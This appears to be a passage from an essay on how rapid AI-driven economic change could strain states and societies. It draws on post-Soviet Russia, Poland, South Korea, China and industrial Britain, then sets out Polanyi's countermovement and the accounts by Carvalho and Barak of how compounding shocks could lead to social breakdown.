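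So the steps came in a different order than in the AI scenario. The state and its planning system broke down first, and people lost their livelihoods as a result. Olivier Blanchard and Michael Kremer explained part of the mechanism in *Disorganization* (1997). Soviet factories often had only one supplier for each part, and the planners made sure it delivered. Once the planners lost that power, a single supplier that found a better customer could halt a whole chain of production. If a factory needs ten parts and each has a 95% chance of arriving, all ten arrive only about 60% of the time. Blanchard and Kremer found that output fell most for goods with complicated production chains.

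Poland changed at least as abruptly as Russia did, with much better results. In January 1990 its government freed most prices and cut subsidies to state firms. Output fell by almost a fifth in two years, and unemployment rose from near zero to about 16% by the end of 1993. But growth returned in 1992, and output passed its 1989 level in about 1996. Men's life expectancy dipped only slightly and then rose.

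Grzegorz Ekiert and Jan Kubik's *Rebellious Civil Society* (1999) found that Poland also had frequent strikes and demonstrations between 1989 and 1993, most of them peaceful and many led by unions. Public revenue stayed above 40% of national income, so the government could pay people who lost their jobs. Pieter Vanhuysse argued in *Divide and Pacify* (2006) that post-communist governments deliberately moved many workers into early retirement and disability pensions, which split the people most likely to protest together.

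The contrast suggests that a working state mattered more than the speed of reform. Vladimir Popov compared a larger group of countries in *Shock Therapy versus Gradualism* (2000) and also argued that the decline of state institutions explained the depth of the slump better than the pace of reform did. But Poland had other advantages. It did not have to build a new state from part of an empire, other governments agreed in 1991 to cancel about half of what it owed them, and it could hope to join the European Union. The comparison is therefore good evidence that a state can survive rapid change, but weaker evidence about why Poland's did.

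### Fast growth under strong states

South Korea and China changed much faster than Britain had during its Industrial Revolution. Between 1700 and 1840, the share of British men working in agriculture fell from 61.2% to 28.6%, according to figures by Nicholas Crafts that Carvalho (2025) cites in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*. In South Korea, farming's share of all workers fell from about 63% in 1963 to about 18% in 1990, roughly seven times as fast. All three countries had serious unrest, but none of their states collapsed:

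| Transition | Speed | Unrest | Public revenue | State capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1780–1850 | Slow | Repeated riots and mass campaigns | Enough to carry a huge debt | Grew |
| Russia, 1990s | Very fast decline | Few mass riots, but war in Chechnya | Collapsed | Fell sharply |
| Poland, 1990s | Very fast reform | Many strikes, little violence | Held up | Held up |
| South Korea, 1961–96 | Fast growth | Uprisings and strike waves | Rose | Grew |
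| China, 1978–2010 | Fast growth | National protests in 1989, then many local ones | Fell, then recovered | Dipped, then grew |

Britain's workers waited a long time to share in growth, and some broke machines. Their largest movement, Chartism, demanded votes for all men. More than three million people signed its petition of 1842, but Parliament rejected it. When revolutions spread across Europe in 1848, the British government enrolled tens of thousands of special constables in London, and the Chartists' mass rally there ended peacefully. By then Parliament had given the middle class the vote, limited children's factory hours, brought back the income tax and repealed the tariffs that kept bread expensive. Force and concessions both helped to keep order, so we can't tell from this case which mattered more.

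In 1963 Mancur Olson argued in *Rapid Growth as a Destabilizing Force* that fast growth can cause upheaval, because many people rise or fall in economic standing and lose their ties to family and village. South Korea's history partly supports his argument. In 1980 the army killed well over a hundred people to crush an uprising in the city of Gwangju. In 1987 huge demonstrations forced the military government to accept direct presidential elections, and more than 3,000 strikes followed. But the state kept its ability to tax, police and educate its people as its form of government changed.

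The Chinese state came closer to weakening. Public revenue fell from about 31% of national income in 1978 to around 10% in the mid-1990s, because the government had relied on profits from state firms, which now faced competition. In 1993 the scholars Wang Shaoguang and Hu Angang warned that the country might break up as Yugoslavia had. A tax reform the next year gave the central government a larger share of tax revenue and its own tax offices, and by 2010 public revenue had recovered to about 20% of national income. The reform worked even though state companies cut more than 30 million jobs around the turn of the century. The police recorded about 8,700 protests and other "mass incidents" in 1993 and about 74,000 in 2004, but most were local and many targeted a particular employer or official.

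These cases show that a state can survive very fast economic change and even a steep fall in revenue. They are less reassuring about AI, because growth in both countries created a huge demand for workers. A farmer's daughter could take a factory job at better pay, and most families could see that their children would be richer. If AI brought similar growth without the demand for workers, governments would have the money, but people would not have the rising wages that made the upheaval bearable. Both countries also relied on repression for much of the period.

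### Polanyi's countermovement

In *The Great Transformation* (1944), Karl Polanyi offered a general account of why societies react to such changes. He argued that labour, land and money are not ordinary goods, since nobody produces people or nature for sale. When governments leave all three to the market, people's lives depend on price changes they can't control, and they demand protection. Polanyi called this pressure for protection a *countermovement*. Factory laws, trade unions, social insurance and tariffs were examples.

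Speed was central to Polanyi's argument. In a passage that Carvalho quotes, Polanyi wrote that a community should, if it can, slow undirected change that is too fast for its welfare. His example was enclosure in Tudor England, where landowners turned ploughed fields into sheep pasture and the Crown repeatedly tried to stop them. Polanyi thought the Crown's efforts, which historians have often treated as failures, delayed enclosure enough for many displaced people to find other work.

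A countermovement can calm a crisis by giving people what they need. Germany introduced sickness insurance in 1883 and later added accident and old-age insurance, partly to win workers away from socialism. Emergency payments similarly supported Americans during the pandemic in 2020.

A countermovement against the market can also make a crisis worse. Polanyi explained fascism as a way out of a deadlock in which workers used parliament to resist the market while employers used their control of industry to resist parliament. Neither side could govern, and many people accepted a dictatorship that promised to end the conflict. Tariffs in the 1930s protected some producers at home but damaged trade and relations between states. Polanyi's theory gives good reason to expect a reaction to AI, but so many policies count as a countermovement that we can't use it to predict which kind.

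In an essay on Windows on Theory, Barak worries that the reaction to AI could swing wildly between rapid deployment and restrictions driven by a popular backlash. In the worst case, the public would block self-driving cars and medical uses while governments hurried to build autonomous weapons. He also doubts that a pause would automatically help societies adapt. Governments responded quickly to COVID-19 but slowly to climate change, and he thinks the effects of AI could, like those of climate change, be gradual, widespread and politically disputed.

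### Institutions that don't speed up

Fast technological change could make every step more likely. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to do research could bring a century of progress in a decade. People would still think and negotiate at their usual speed, and many institutions would keep their fixed schedules, so history would not simply take the same course in less time. The paper calls this *asymmetric acceleration* and compares the result to living through the last hundred years of technology while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

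The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 lasted 13 days. At ten times the speed, it would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the American deliberations, later wrote that the group would probably have chosen a much riskier course if it had been forced to decide within 24 hours. Rapid job losses could also leave legislatures, courts and tax offices too little time to deliberate, and they might still be arguing about one set of layoffs when the next one came.

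But slow institutions also protect people, because governments have more time when employers adopt AI gradually. The danger is greatest if companies learn to keep up with the technology and public bodies don't. In an emergency, though, a state can act much faster than usual, at least when its leaders broadly agree on what to do. Poland's parliament passed its main economic reforms within weeks in December 1989. AI advisers might also help future governments decide faster, as the paper says.

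### Carvalho's account of social breakdown

Jean-Paul Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, has written one of the fullest accounts of how these failures could reinforce one another. He calls this a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but extremely harmful outcome, and gives no probability for it.

In his scenario, governments relax the law to speed up AI development, and the leading AI companies use their advantages to buy or dominate much of the economy. Displaced workers stop paying income tax just as more of them need support. Governments then have to bargain with the AI companies for revenue, which gives the companies a say in what governments fund.

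Carvalho thinks the rich might eventually leave the market. Today, a family that owns a car factory sells cars, pays staff and buys food, and the state taxes each transaction. If the family converted the factory to make robots, and the robots grew its food and ran its household, most of those transactions would disappear. Measured national income could shrink even while the family lived better. Taxes on sales and wages would raise less, but the state could still tax the land and the robots if it had the power to collect.

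Carvalho adds a feedback loop that the other accounts leave out, in which people become less capable as AI improves. If an AI system went from beating half of all programmers to beating 85% of them, fewer students would learn programming. The same system would then beat a larger share of the next generation, and employers would have more reason to use it. Children would grow up with fewer working adults to learn from. Carvalho's closest precedent is the destruction of indigenous societies under colonial rule. But colonisers took land and children by force, so that history is much better evidence about the effects of conquest than about those of a new technology. His essay also contains a counterexample. Go players studied the AI systems that had beaten them and changed how they played, and in 2023 an amateur beat a top program by exploiting a weakness that another computer program had helped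 to find.

In Carvalho's scenario, the second step, unrest, doesn't happen, because he expects surveillance to suppress dissent and personalised virtual worlds to keep people occupied. Like Drago and Laine, he thinks people who could no longer threaten a revolt would lose much of their leverage. If he is right, the worst outcome might be one without unrest, in which a small group keeps order for itself and abandons everyone else. Polanyi's countermovement would then fail because the people who wanted protection, however many there were, would lack the power to get it.

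Unlike Polanyi, Carvalho thinks slowing the technology would be unwise and nearly impossible. He would limit how much of the economy any person or company can control, and he wants countries outside the United States to develop their own AI. He also proposes choosing some legislators by lot, as ancient Athens did with many of its officials, so that money has less influence over who governs. He accepts that the danger would be smaller if powerful AI turned out to be cheap, because then a few companies could not control it.

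### Barak's "hot mess"

Barak thinks shocks that a country could survive separately might be disastrous together. His list includes minor AI accidents that frighten people, rising inequality, disinformation, economic pain and nuclear powers that fear losing their deterrent. He compares the situation to 1914, when no government wanted a four-year world war. He thinks the shocks would probably overlap because AI would bring several radical changes in a short time.

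He is less worried than Carvalho about a permanent underclass, as long as elections survive. Many Republican and Democratic voters alike fear or dislike AI, and he expects politicians to respond if most voters suffer. But he warns that legislatures and courts have adopted AI more slowly than the executive branch, so they might not be able to restrain the executive. A remedy for one danger can also increase another. For example, restricting the best models to the government would keep them from terrorists but concentrate power and alarm rival states.

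Barak's illustrative first-strike story has about seven links, from job losses blamed on AI to a secret Chinese programme and a surprise attack. If each link had a 70% chance once the previous ones had happened, the full story would have about an 8% chance of coming true. Barak doesn't claim that events would follow this exact path, and a catastrophe could begin with an accident or a trade dispute instead. If there were ten possible paths to catastrophe, each independent of the others and with a 1% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be almost 10%, so the overall danger can be much more likely than any one detailed story about it.
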